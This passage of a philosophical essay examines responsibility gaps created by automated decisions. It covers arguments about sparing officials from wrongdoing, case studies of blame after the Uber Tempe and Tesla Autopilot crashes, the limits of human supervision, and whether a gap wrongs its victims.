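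There is also little evidence that secrecy comforts the people affected. In Botti and colleagues' first experiment, students who did not have to choose felt better than those who did, but only if the doctors had told them about both options. Those who did not know that treatment could have continued felt as bad as the students who had to choose. The experiment concealed an option rather than the weight given to each consideration, so it neither supports nor refutes Danaher's view.

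Relief from tragic choices might not require opacity. A public body could debate how to allocate ventilators, publish the rule and let software or a clerk apply it. Doctors would no longer have to choose between their patients, and patients' families could ask the people who made the rule to defend it.

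## Sparing people responsibility for wrongdoing

Most wrong decisions do not involve a tragic choice. An official who refuses a valid benefits claim because she skipped a page of the form did not face a dilemma and may never feel bad about it, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to hand her work to a machine. Mainz and colleagues think there is a reason, because having done wrong is bad for the official regardless of how she feels.

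Mainz and colleagues describe a benefits office where applicants do equally well under human officials and an AI system, because both make the same errors at the same rate. When officials err through prejudice or recklessness, they are responsible for wronging someone, whereas no one is fully responsible for the system's errors. If being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, the human office has all the bad features of the automated one, plus this harm to its officials. That gives the government a pro tanto reason to automate. Mainz and colleagues accept that there are also good reasons to want a responsible person, for instance so that someone can make amends to the applicants.

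### Why wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer

Wrongdoing often has bad consequences for the person who does it. She may lose her job, have to pay compensation or feel guilty. Mainz and colleagues point out that punishment is bad for her even when it is justified, and that societies accept this harm because punishment deters people and expresses blame. It would be better if punishment were never needed.

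A government could reduce this burden without automating anything, by treating officials less harshly when they make mistakes. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) argues that blame and punishment do real harm and that there are better alternatives. She mentions Mainz and colleagues only in a footnote, as a rare exception in a debate where most participants assume that moral responsibility is vital to a meaningful life. If she is right about blame, the way officials are blamed needs reform in every office, including those that will never use AI.

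The more controversial claim is that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad in itself. Mainz and colleagues ask you to imagine that your daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. Their injuries are equally severe. One of them attacked the other, who defended herself permissibly. The security footage is corrupted and neither remembers the fight, so no one will ever find out who started it. You should still hope, for Anna's sake, that she did not. Since no one will ever blame her, the consequences of blame cannot explain this hope.

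They take the idea from Tadros's *Distributing Responsibility* (2020), which includes a harder test. A teacher seats two similar boys, Billy and Bobby, next to different classmates. One classmate is a bad influence, and at 20 the boy who sat next to him commits a serious assault. Everyone mistakenly believes the other boy did it, and a court punishes him. Tadros says that if Billy were his son, he would rather Billy were innocent and punished than guilty and unpunished, as long as the punishment was not too severe. Most people he has asked agree, though he admits this is unscientific.

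Another of Tadros's cases separates responsibility from merely taking part. You wake from a coma and learn that you and someone else assaulted a person together, but that one of you was under hypnosis. In that position, Tadros would hope that he was the one under hypnosis. He suggests that people have a special moral status because they can recognise and respond to reasons, and that a wrongdoer's life goes worse because she uses this ability badly.

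These cases make it plausible that serious wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, but they all involve violence. A parent who would be horrified to learn that Anna had attacked someone might hardly mind that she had once misread a benefits form. Some errors may not be wrongs at all. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that a person can be responsible for harming someone even if her action was neither wrong nor blameworthy. An official deceived by a forged document may be responsible in this way for a mistaken refusal. If so, automating the decision would not spare her any wrongdoing.

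### The two recruiters

Mainz and colleagues distinguish their argument from Danaher's with the case of Smith and Jones, who screen job applications for a large company and reject black applicants because of their skin colour. Smith enjoys it, while Jones stopped caring years ago and does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, so a machine could not bring them relief. Yet Mainz and colleagues think both men would benefit if a machine replaced them, assuming the company could not find other people to do the job. Someone might find out and sue them, or they might one day feel ashamed. Even if neither happens, their lives go worse because of what they do.

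The example does separate the two arguments, but much of its appeal comes from the applicants' interests, because readers naturally picture a machine that would treat black applicants fairly. To match the benefits office, the machine would have to reject the same people as Smith and Jones, as it might if the company had trained it on their past decisions. The applicants would then gain nothing, and a company that knew this and used the machine anyway would be discriminating against them. It may still be better for Smith and Jones to no longer be the ones discriminating, but it is much less obvious that the company should switch to the machine.

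### Desert, credit and paternalism

Retributivists, who think it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, may say that the government can ignore what is bad for a wrongdoer because she deserves to suffer. Mainz and colleagues reply that she deserves only a limited amount of suffering. For example, officials who have to rely on misleading information through no fault of their own would deserve little suffering, but being responsible for denying people money they need could make them suffer a lot.

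This is an awkward example because officials who are not at fault may not be wrongdoers. A simpler reply is that retributivism is a view about how to treat people who have done wrong. Someone who thinks that burglars ought to suffer can still welcome a change that leaves fewer people deserving punishment.

Another objection is that automation also takes away the credit for doing right. Philosophers sometimes call it an *achievement gap* when a machine produces a good result that no person can claim as an achievement. Tadros thinks responsibility for good deeds is valuable in itself too. If Billy saves a life and Bobby gets the credit, Billy's parents still have reason to be glad that he was the one who saved it.

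Mainz and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that doing right is good for a person, but deny that doing right is always as good for them as doing wrong is bad. They compare a recruiter who judges two applications correctly with one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If each correct decision counted for +10 and each wrong one for −10, both recruiters would score +20, yet it seems better to be the first. But the second recruiter has a victim and the first does not, so concern for the victim might explain why being the first seems better.

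Mainz and colleagues also argue that automation can be better even if right and wrong decisions count equally. If a right decision is worth 10 to the people who make it and a wrong one −10, and they decide correctly only four times in ten, each decision is worth an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to them, or −20 over ten decisions. If a machine decides instead, the value is zero because no one is responsible for anything. Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to be wrong this often in practice.

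The same calculation gives a different answer for a competent office. If officials decide 95 per cent of claims correctly, handing the work to a machine benefits them only if each error is more than 19 times as bad for them as a correct decision is good. That may be true of routine claims, since approving a valid form is a small achievement, but it is harder to believe of surgeons or teachers. By this calculation, the argument is strongest for the people who make the most errors. But an office that gets most claims wrong needs better decisions for the applicants' sake, and the machine is assumed to decide just as badly.

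The third objection is that taking people's work away for their own good is paternalistic. Doctors would rightly protest if a health service replaced them all to save them from doing wrong. Mainz and colleagues reply that their claim about value still stands, because the objection shows at most that other considerations can outweigh that value, including the meaning many people find in difficult work. If a hospital automates a task for another reason, such as speed, having fewer people responsible for wrongdoing is a further advantage.

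Tadros replies more boldly that deciding for oneself to commit a serious wrong has no value that others must respect. He also thinks that keeping people away from bad influences is a mild form of interference. But the boys in his example are seven years old, and the teacher only chooses where they sit. A health service that replaced its doctors would prevent adults from making good decisions as well as bad ones, and would end their careers.

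### How far the argument extends

If the risk of wrongdoing is a reason to remove people from benefits decisions, it is also a reason to remove them from friendship, politics and raising children, where people often wrong one another. This implication is strange but not absurd, and Mainz and colleagues can accept it because their reason is only pro tanto and the value of each activity easily outweighs it.

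Automation is also an odd way to serve this interest in practice. Tadros's real examples are policies that stop people from doing wrong. He cites the historian Elizabeth Hinton's account of how American authorities in the 1970s tended to rehabilitate young white offenders and imprison young black ones, which probably led some of the black offenders to commit more crimes. Tadros thinks this was unjust partly because young black offenders had an interest in not becoming wrongdoers. Rehabilitating them would also have spared their later victims. Replacing an official with an equally inaccurate machine spares only the official. Better training, smaller caseloads and a second reader for doubtful claims could help both the official and the applicants, so the government should consider these measures first.

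### The person who installs the system

Automation also leaves someone responsible for choosing the system. Suppose that 50 officials together wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, and a minister replaces them with software that wrongly refuses just as many. If she knew that a more accurate system was affordable, she has wronged all 1,000 people. The number of wrongdoers would fall from 50 to one, but the minister would be a much worse wrongdoer than any of the officials she replaced.

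If the software is the best available and applicants have a proper way to appeal, the minister may have done nothing wrong, and the change does reduce the number of wrongdoers. But her decision is then justified because it treats applicants acceptably. Sparing the officials cannot justify it, so Mainz and colleagues' argument can matter only once the system is acceptable on other grounds. They do not try to settle the question of the installer, and they assume for the sake of argument that a government can deliberately create a responsibility gap.

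The minister might also be responsible for the gap itself. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a mathematical analysis, notes that when no one is responsible, the managers who assign tasks are often responsible for that. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls this *second-order responsibility* and gives the example of an academic conference. A reviewer who does not review a paper assigned to him is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, no one is responsible for the missing review, and the chair is responsible for that gap. Being responsible for a gap is bad for the minister only if creating it was wrong, so this does not refute Mainz and colleagues. But she does have to defend creating the gap, and if she blames the software instead, she is guilty of what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering.

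### Soldiers and moral risk

Erich Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, makes a parallel argument about war. He starts from the principle Bradley Strawser uses to defend remotely piloted drones, that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends the principle to psychological risk, such as trauma, and to *moral risk*, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. He thinks there are strong moral reasons to use autonomous weapons if they obey the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled drones do on average. He claims that these reasons count against a ban, but not that they are decisive.

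Unlike Mainz and colleagues, Riesen denies that there would be a responsibility gap. He expects culpability to move from young soldiers to designers, companies, governments and international bodies, and to become more widely shared. He illustrates the benefit with a planned drone strike on a house that contains three high-level targets and three civilians. The decision falls either to one commander or to a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers who vote in secret. Riesen prefers the panel even if both would make the same wrong decision. He thinks culpability, like pain, is worse when one person bears 100 units than when 100 people bear one unit each.

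Suppose, for example, that the badness of culpability for a person is the square of its amount. A commander with eleven units suffers a badness of 121, while eleven panel members with one unit each suffer a total of 11. But this assumes that the members divide a fixed amount of culpability between them. Tadros points out that two people can each be fully responsible for the same event, and Kiener says the same about answerability for a car crash. If every member who votes for the strike is fully culpable for it, using a panel increases the total culpability instead of dividing it.

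Riesen's standard for the weapons is also too low by Simpson and Müller's test, which requires them to be safer for civilians than human soldiers are. If the weapons are only as safe as soldiers, the army protects its soldiers' consciences without giving civilians any added safety in return.

### The wrongdoer's interest and the victim's

Mainz and colleagues assume that software and officials make errors at the same rate, so they avoid weighing officials against applicants. Real systems will rarely match people, so a government needs to know how many additional errors it could accept to spare its officials. Suppose that being responsible for a wrongful refusal is a tenth as bad for the official as the refusal is for the applicant. If each refusal counts as one unit of harm, 1,000 wrongful refusals by officials cause 1,100 units. Software that wrongly refused 1,090 people would cause 1,090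 units, which by this count is an improvement. But 90 more people would go without money they were owed so that officials could avoid being wrongdoers, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to those applicants.

Giving the wrongdoer's interest more weight makes the result worse. Tadros says that if he woke from a coma after a serious assault, he would much rather learn that he had been the victim than the attacker, as long as the consequences were not awful. If being the attacker is worse for a person than being the victim, adding up the harms would favour a machine that doubled the number of victims but left no one responsible. People may prefer suffering a wrong to committing one, but they are not entitled to make that choice for somebody else.

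Tadros himself limits what wrongdoers can claim. He argues that, other things being equal, distributive justice favours giving them more resources than other people, to compensate for their bad luck in becoming wrongdoers. But he adds that this would encourage wrongdoing, and that an attacker can have a more stringent duty than anyone else to help his victim, even if fulfilling it leaves him worse off. It would be surprising if the attacker's interest in not being a wrongdoer could justify creating more victims.

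The same three philosophers appeal only to patients' interests when they discuss less accurate machines in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023). In their example, doctors detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 90 patients out of 100, but too late to save ten of them. A system that detects only 80 cases could still save more lives by finding them hours earlier. Their other reason is that a cheaper system can free money for treating more serious illnesses. They do not suggest that a hospital should accept any additional missed diagnoses to spare its doctors responsibility for their mistakes.

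## The harm done by insisting on a culprit

Mainz and colleagues want to spare officials responsibility for wrongs they really commit. A more familiar worry is that people will blame someone who did nothing wrong, or much less than others did, because she was closest to the machine when it hurt somebody. This leads to another argument for accepting culpability gaps:

1. After a serious accident, people want someone to blame.
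2. When a machine was in control, the easiest person to blame is often someone who could have done little to prevent the accident.
3. Blaming her wrongs her and draws attention away from faults in the system.
4. So if there is no one else who deserves the blame, it is better to blame no one.

Suppose the taxi company had employed someone to watch 20 cars on a screen, and a court convicted him over the accident with the mirror, though he had about a second to notice that one of the cars was not slowing down. The responsibility gap would remain, but he would have a criminal record, the injured woman would be wrongly told that he was to blame, and the company would have less reason to examine its cameras.

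Danaher similarly counts scapegoating among the harms of making people take responsibility for tragic choices. People can also blame themselves unfairly. In her Jotwell review, Crootof recalls an argument that fully autonomous cars should have no steering wheel, because the person sitting behind one might feel guilty about a death that no human reflexes could have prevented.

### Moral crumple zones

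A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system she only partly controlled and protecting the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how the system divides control and how journalists report the accident.

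One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. A presidential commission also described wider problems, but said that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

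In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

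These cases show that operators can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. She points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. This suggests that waiting for an investigation before blaming anyone may protect operators.

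### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timings below, except the third, which is calculated from the NTSB's braking tests.

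| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop the car before it reaches her |
| 1.2 | The system calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

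The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered such pedestrians. The software suppressed hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it did not brake if braking could only make a collision less severe.

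Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 out of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

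Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

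The prosecutors considered Uber first. Yavapai County's attorney took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with the company. In March 2019, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and returned the case to Maricopa (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). It gave no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation (KTNV).

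The law journal article asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's timings suggest that an attentive operator would not have needed to. But by the time the system recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop before reaching Herzberg, although braking might still have slowed it or given her time to get clear. Vasquez could reliably have prevented the crash only by watching the road continuously, on a route she had already completed 73 times with the software driving.

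This makes Vasquez a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view and working brakes, and she chose to watch a show when she was supposed to be watching the road. She deserved some blame, but Uber had chosen to depend on one person's attention and had failed to check whether she was attentive. A company can be at fault without having committed a crime, so the prosecutor's decision does not show that Uber did nothing wrong. The unfairness in Tempe was that the criminal law punished only Vasquez. Several people were probably at fault, so there was no responsibility gap to leave open.

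### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury divided the blame in a similar case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so he was supposed to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

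Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable, leaving 67 per cent for McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

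The jury had to consider what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Elish quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, warning in 2015 that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 advertisement in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". A company that tells customers this is in a weak position to argue later that they alone were to blame for not paying attention.

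Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a poor reason on its own, because someone can contribute less to a crash and still have behaved worse. The foundation's stronger claim is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

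The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026, while the appeal was still pending, that Tesla blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness and denied that the car was defective.

The two cases are hard to compare directly, because the Tempe prosecutors had to decide who had committed a crime, and Uber's settlement meant that no jury divided responsibility between the company and Vasquez. But the Benavides verdict shows that a court can hold a distracted driver mainly responsible and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible. Reaching such a verdict can be slow and difficult. This one came more than six years after the crash, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after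 an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. Without such evidence, a jury may blame the driver simply because his mistake is the easiest to see.

### Putting a human in charge

A common remedy for responsibility gaps is to require a person to supervise the machine or approve its decisions. This gives investigators someone to question, but it prevents harm only if that person can catch the machine's errors.

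The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It reviewed research on *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Researchers have found this in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and in studies of aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as machines become more reliable. Elish adds that operators lose skills they no longer practise, which may help to explain why the Air France pilots failed to recover from a stall.

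Most of this research concerns people who watch a machine while it runs. An official who approves decisions one at a time has an advantage, because nothing happens until she signs. But if she has to approve 400 automated benefits decisions in an eight-hour day, she has only 72 seconds for each. If the software makes two errors a day and she catches one, a wrong decision goes out under her name every day. Whether she is to blame depends on whether a careful person with the same information could have found the error in 72 seconds, and on whether her managers would have let her take longer. If they wouldn't have, she has only the kind of "pseudo-choice" that *Don't blame me* warns about.

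Better working conditions can make both supervision and blame more reasonable. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed cameras that alerted them and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. An operator who ignored those alerts to watch television would be much more clearly at fault than Vasquez was. But even that operator would not be to blame for missing something that an attentive person would also have missed.

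According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in an emergency, and stopped designing cars that depended on this. Without a driver, there is no one in the car to blame unfairly, though there may also be no one to blame at all. If a human supervisor would rarely catch an error, accepting that possibility is better than employing a supervisor mainly so that there is somebody to blame.

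### Blaming the right people

Someone who wants to close responsibility gaps can reply that unfair blame is a reason to allocate blame better, not to stop allocating it. This reply succeeds in the cases people usually cite. Investigators could examine the managers as well as the operators at Three Mile Island, and Uber's decisions about braking and staffing in Tempe. If prosecutors had dropped the charge against Vasquez and done nothing else, they would have spared her some unfairness, but Uber's managers would still have escaped blame.

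The reply fails when no one was at fault. In the accident with the mirror, all the parties were careful, so shifting the blame from one to another, or dividing it among them, would only change who was treated unjustly.

Insisting on a culprit also fails when someone may have been at fault but the evidence cannot show who. Suppose investigators know that one of two engineers disabled a safety check, but the records are missing and each accuses the other. This is not a true responsibility gap, because one of them is responsible. But a court that convicted one at random would have an even chance of punishing an innocent person, so it should convict neither. If the company destroyed the records, the court can still hold it responsible for that.

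Investigators can find out what happened without blaming anyone. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages, but it still identified errors by both Vasquez and Uber. By then, Uber had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had reprogrammed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Neither change required a conviction. A taxi company that wants the public to accept that no one was to blame for an accident should first have to give investigators the evidence they would need to disprove that claim.

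## Whether a gap wrongs the victim

When no one is at fault for an accident, blaming no one is fair to the engineers and operators, but the injured person may feel it is unfair to her. Her complaint has to be about more than her injury. Harming someone means making her worse off, whereas wronging her means breaching a duty to her. Lightning that strikes a hiker harms him, but no one has wronged him. A stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out has wronged you, even if he touches nothing and you never find out.

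Anyone who claims that a gap wrongs its victims must say who owed them a duty and when that party breached it. Current machines cannot have such a duty because they cannot understand one. The remaining candidates are the people who built or deployed the machine and the society that allowed them to.

Two other people are useful comparisons with the hiker. Andy hallucinated after taking mefloquine, which in Simpson and Müller's example is as reliable as it ought to be. Ruth has cancer, and her health service's software refuses her an expensive drug.

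### Someone to resent

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates gaps in compensation, which he thinks the law can close, from a *retribution gap*, which is much harder to close. In outline, he argues:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either the agent itself or someone responsible for it.
2. Robots will cause more and more of these harms.
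3. Neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment for them.
4. So people will look for a culprit and will not find one.

Most of his evidence concerns the first step. People tend to see agents behind events, especially when something moves unexpectedly. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggest that people base punishment more on what the offender deserves than on whether it will deter or reform anyone.

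Danaher thinks only people who intended harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, deserve retribution. A retribution gap can therefore exist without a culpability gap. If an engineer at the taxi company had carelessly skipped one test, she would be to blame for the accident with the mirror, but on this view she would not deserve retribution.

Danaher says his argument is not primarily ethical. He describes a mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment allow, but he does not object to robots because of it. The mismatch gives a victim grounds for complaint only if somebody owes her a culprit. The engineers cannot have a duty to her to be guilty. Perhaps society wrongs her by licensing self-driving cars, knowing that some people they injure will have no one to punish. But doctors prescribe mefloquine knowing that some patients will hallucinate through no one's fault,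 and it would be strange for Andy to complain that nobody had behaved badly.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, dismisses this complaint for two reasons. A frustrated wish to blame someone hardly justifies the alarm about gaps, and it is odd to want more blameworthy behaviour so that people can satisfy that wish. The second reason is stronger. If an engineer had ignored a warning about reflections in one of the two otherwise identical versions of the mirror accident, the woman would have someone to resent in that version, but only because someone had wronged her. Anyone who prefers that version for her sake is therefore wishing an additional wrong on her.

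Strawson's account of resentment supports this conclusion. In *Freedom and Resentment*, he observes that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. We resent the ill will or indifference that people show us. If nobody showed the woman either, she has nobody to resent, but that doesn't mean anyone has withheld something from her.

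Gogoshin surveys other theories of what blame is for, and several have the same implication. On one theory, a victim who blames someone is protesting against the suggestion that people may treat her that way. On another, she is trying to make the wrongdoer understand what he did. Neither purpose applies when everyone took proper care of her safety. Gogoshin herself thinks that AI creates no new problem for moral responsibility and does not threaten what is worth having in it, such as encouraging people to behave responsibly.

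Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, challenges the desire for retribution itself. He uses a *debunking argument*, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming the belief is true. Danaher's evidence could support such an argument. He reports that punishing activates part of the brain's reward circuit, and that researchers have used the tendency to see agents everywhere to explain religious beliefs. People who think a god threw the lightning may want someone punished for the hiker's injuries, but their desire is not evidence that anyone should be.

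If debunking works, it undermines the case for retribution against murderers as well as engineers. A defender of gaps doesn't need the debunking argument, because even a committed retributivist wants to punish only the guilty. Danaher's evidence still matters for predicting how people will react. He worries that they will lose trust in the law if it cannot give them the punishment they want. Königs replies that the law can still punish people who use machines carelessly, which might satisfy the public's desire for justice. That reply helps little when everyone was careful, but a loss of public trust harms society and doesn't mean that anyone has wronged the victim.

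The woman may have a legitimate complaint if nobody investigates. She does not know whether anyone was careless, and Königs concedes that how much care is enough is hard to determine with new and unpredictable technology, so some people will escape blame they deserve. The company or the police wrong her if they stop looking for a careless person because the car was "autonomous", even if it later turns out that nobody was careless.

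### Old gaps and avoidable ones

Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that the responsibility gap is not new, cannot be avoided, and is not a problem. Some disasters that did not involve AI support the first claim. Da Silva mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill and an airliner's crash into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which philosophers have offered as possible gaps. Some individuals were responsible in each case, but on the leading theories their combined responsibility does not account for all the harm. People's understandable wish for someone to be penalised or apologise remains partly unmet.

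An old problem can still be harmful, since institutions can wrong people in the same way for centuries. It would matter more if gaps were unavoidable, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But even if a society cannot avoid all gaps, it can avoid particular ones. Unlike the lightning, which no one could have stopped, the gap in Ruth's case was avoidable, because her health service could have asked a doctor to decide whether she should have the drug.

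Champagne (2025) calls the view that gaps exist but are not problematic "Königs' compromise" and asks whether it is tenable. It seems tenable for culpability gaps, at least as far as the victim's complaint goes. But Königs defines responsibility as being justly open to praise or blame, so his conclusion does not extend to a victim who accepts that no one is to blame and wants to know why the system treated her as it did.

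### Someone to explain

Coeckelbergh thinks of responsibility as a relationship between those who act and those whom their actions affect. As Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) summarise his view in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, people should attend to this relationship to answer for what an autonomous system does. On this view, Ruth would be owed reasons whether or not anyone was at fault. Vallor and Vierkant think the real gap is an imbalance of vulnerability. When one person injures another, the victim's reproach can shame him or damage his standing, but a machine is not vulnerable to the person it injures.

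No one owes the hiker a justification for the lightning strike, although a meteorologist may be able to explain it. Andy can ask for more. The drug company may not know why he hallucinated when another patient did not, but it can tell him how often this happens and why the protection against malaria is worth the risk. It also had a duty to warn him beforehand. If it warned him and has told him this, he seems to have no claim to further explanation, because no one decided that he in particular should hallucinate.

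Like Andy, the injured woman is the victim of a general risk. The taxi company can likewise tell her why it thought the cars were safe enough, although it cannot explain why this one failed to stop. Its justification has to be better than the one Andy received, because he chose to take the drug and she did not choose to share the road with driverless cars.

Ruth's case is different because the health service has used the software to decide something about her. Suppose the software refused her the drug because someone had entered another patient's liver disease in her record. If the health service can tell her only that she scored 41 and needed 50, she has no way to find the error. If it tells her about the liver disease, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. So an explanation protects her chance of treatment as well as satisfying her wish to understand.

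People cannot escape a duty by deliberately making themselves unable to perform it. A debtor who gives away all his money the day before a loan is due wrongs the lender, even though he really cannot pay the next morning. Similarly, if a health service owes its patients reasons for its decisions, it wrongs them when it starts using software that cannot supply those reasons. This holds even if, on the principle that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use against responsibility gaps, the service cannot owe Ruth an explanation that no engineer can give. If the software's reasons are available but the managers withhold them, the wrong comes later, when they turn down Ruth's request.

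People's explanations are not always reliable either. A doctor may refuse out of prejudice and give a respectable reason. But Ruth can challenge the stated reason, and an appeal panel can ask whether it justifies the refusal. The health service could offer her the same protection when software applies published criteria, as long as the service tells her which criteria she failed to meet.

### Someone who bore the weight

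Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks Ruth can have a complaint even if the refusal was correct. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is entitled to *recognition respect*, a term that Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person to endorse the decision as her own, aware of what it will mean for that individual. Susienka calls this *bearing the moral weight*.
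3. AI systems cannot do this, because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability.
4. So an institution that leaves such a decision to AI fails to respect the person, however accurate the decision is.

Susienka avoids the term "responsibility gap" because writers mostly use it for cases where something has gone wrong and no one can answer for it. Her gap would remain even if the health service explained every refusal and compensated people for any errors, and even if it made no errors. On her account, the wrong happens when the decision is made, and it is committed by the people with a duty to Ruth, such as a doctor who merely passes on the software's output or managers who leave him no time to do more.

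Susienka's argument does not apply to the hiker or the woman with the mirror, since no one was deciding their cases. She deliberately sets aside driverless cars and autonomous weapons to focus mainly on less hurried decisions within relationships, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants. These include the decisions that Danaher, in his later paper on tragic choices, would most like to hand over. He wants to relieve the doctor of a burden, but Susienka thinks the patient is entitled to have somebody carry it. She says that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold".

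Königs does not discuss her argument, which is more recent than his paper, but he replies to a similar one. Sparrow claims that killing enemies with autonomous weapons disrespects them if no one is responsible for their deaths. Königs makes three points in response, and says that they also apply outside war:

- Expressing respect matters very little compared with saving even one life.
- There are other ways to express it, such as building monuments or observing a minute's silence, and the most powerful is to do everything possible to avoid killing civilians.
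- What counts as disrespectful is a matter of convention, and people can change a convention that stands in the way of something better.

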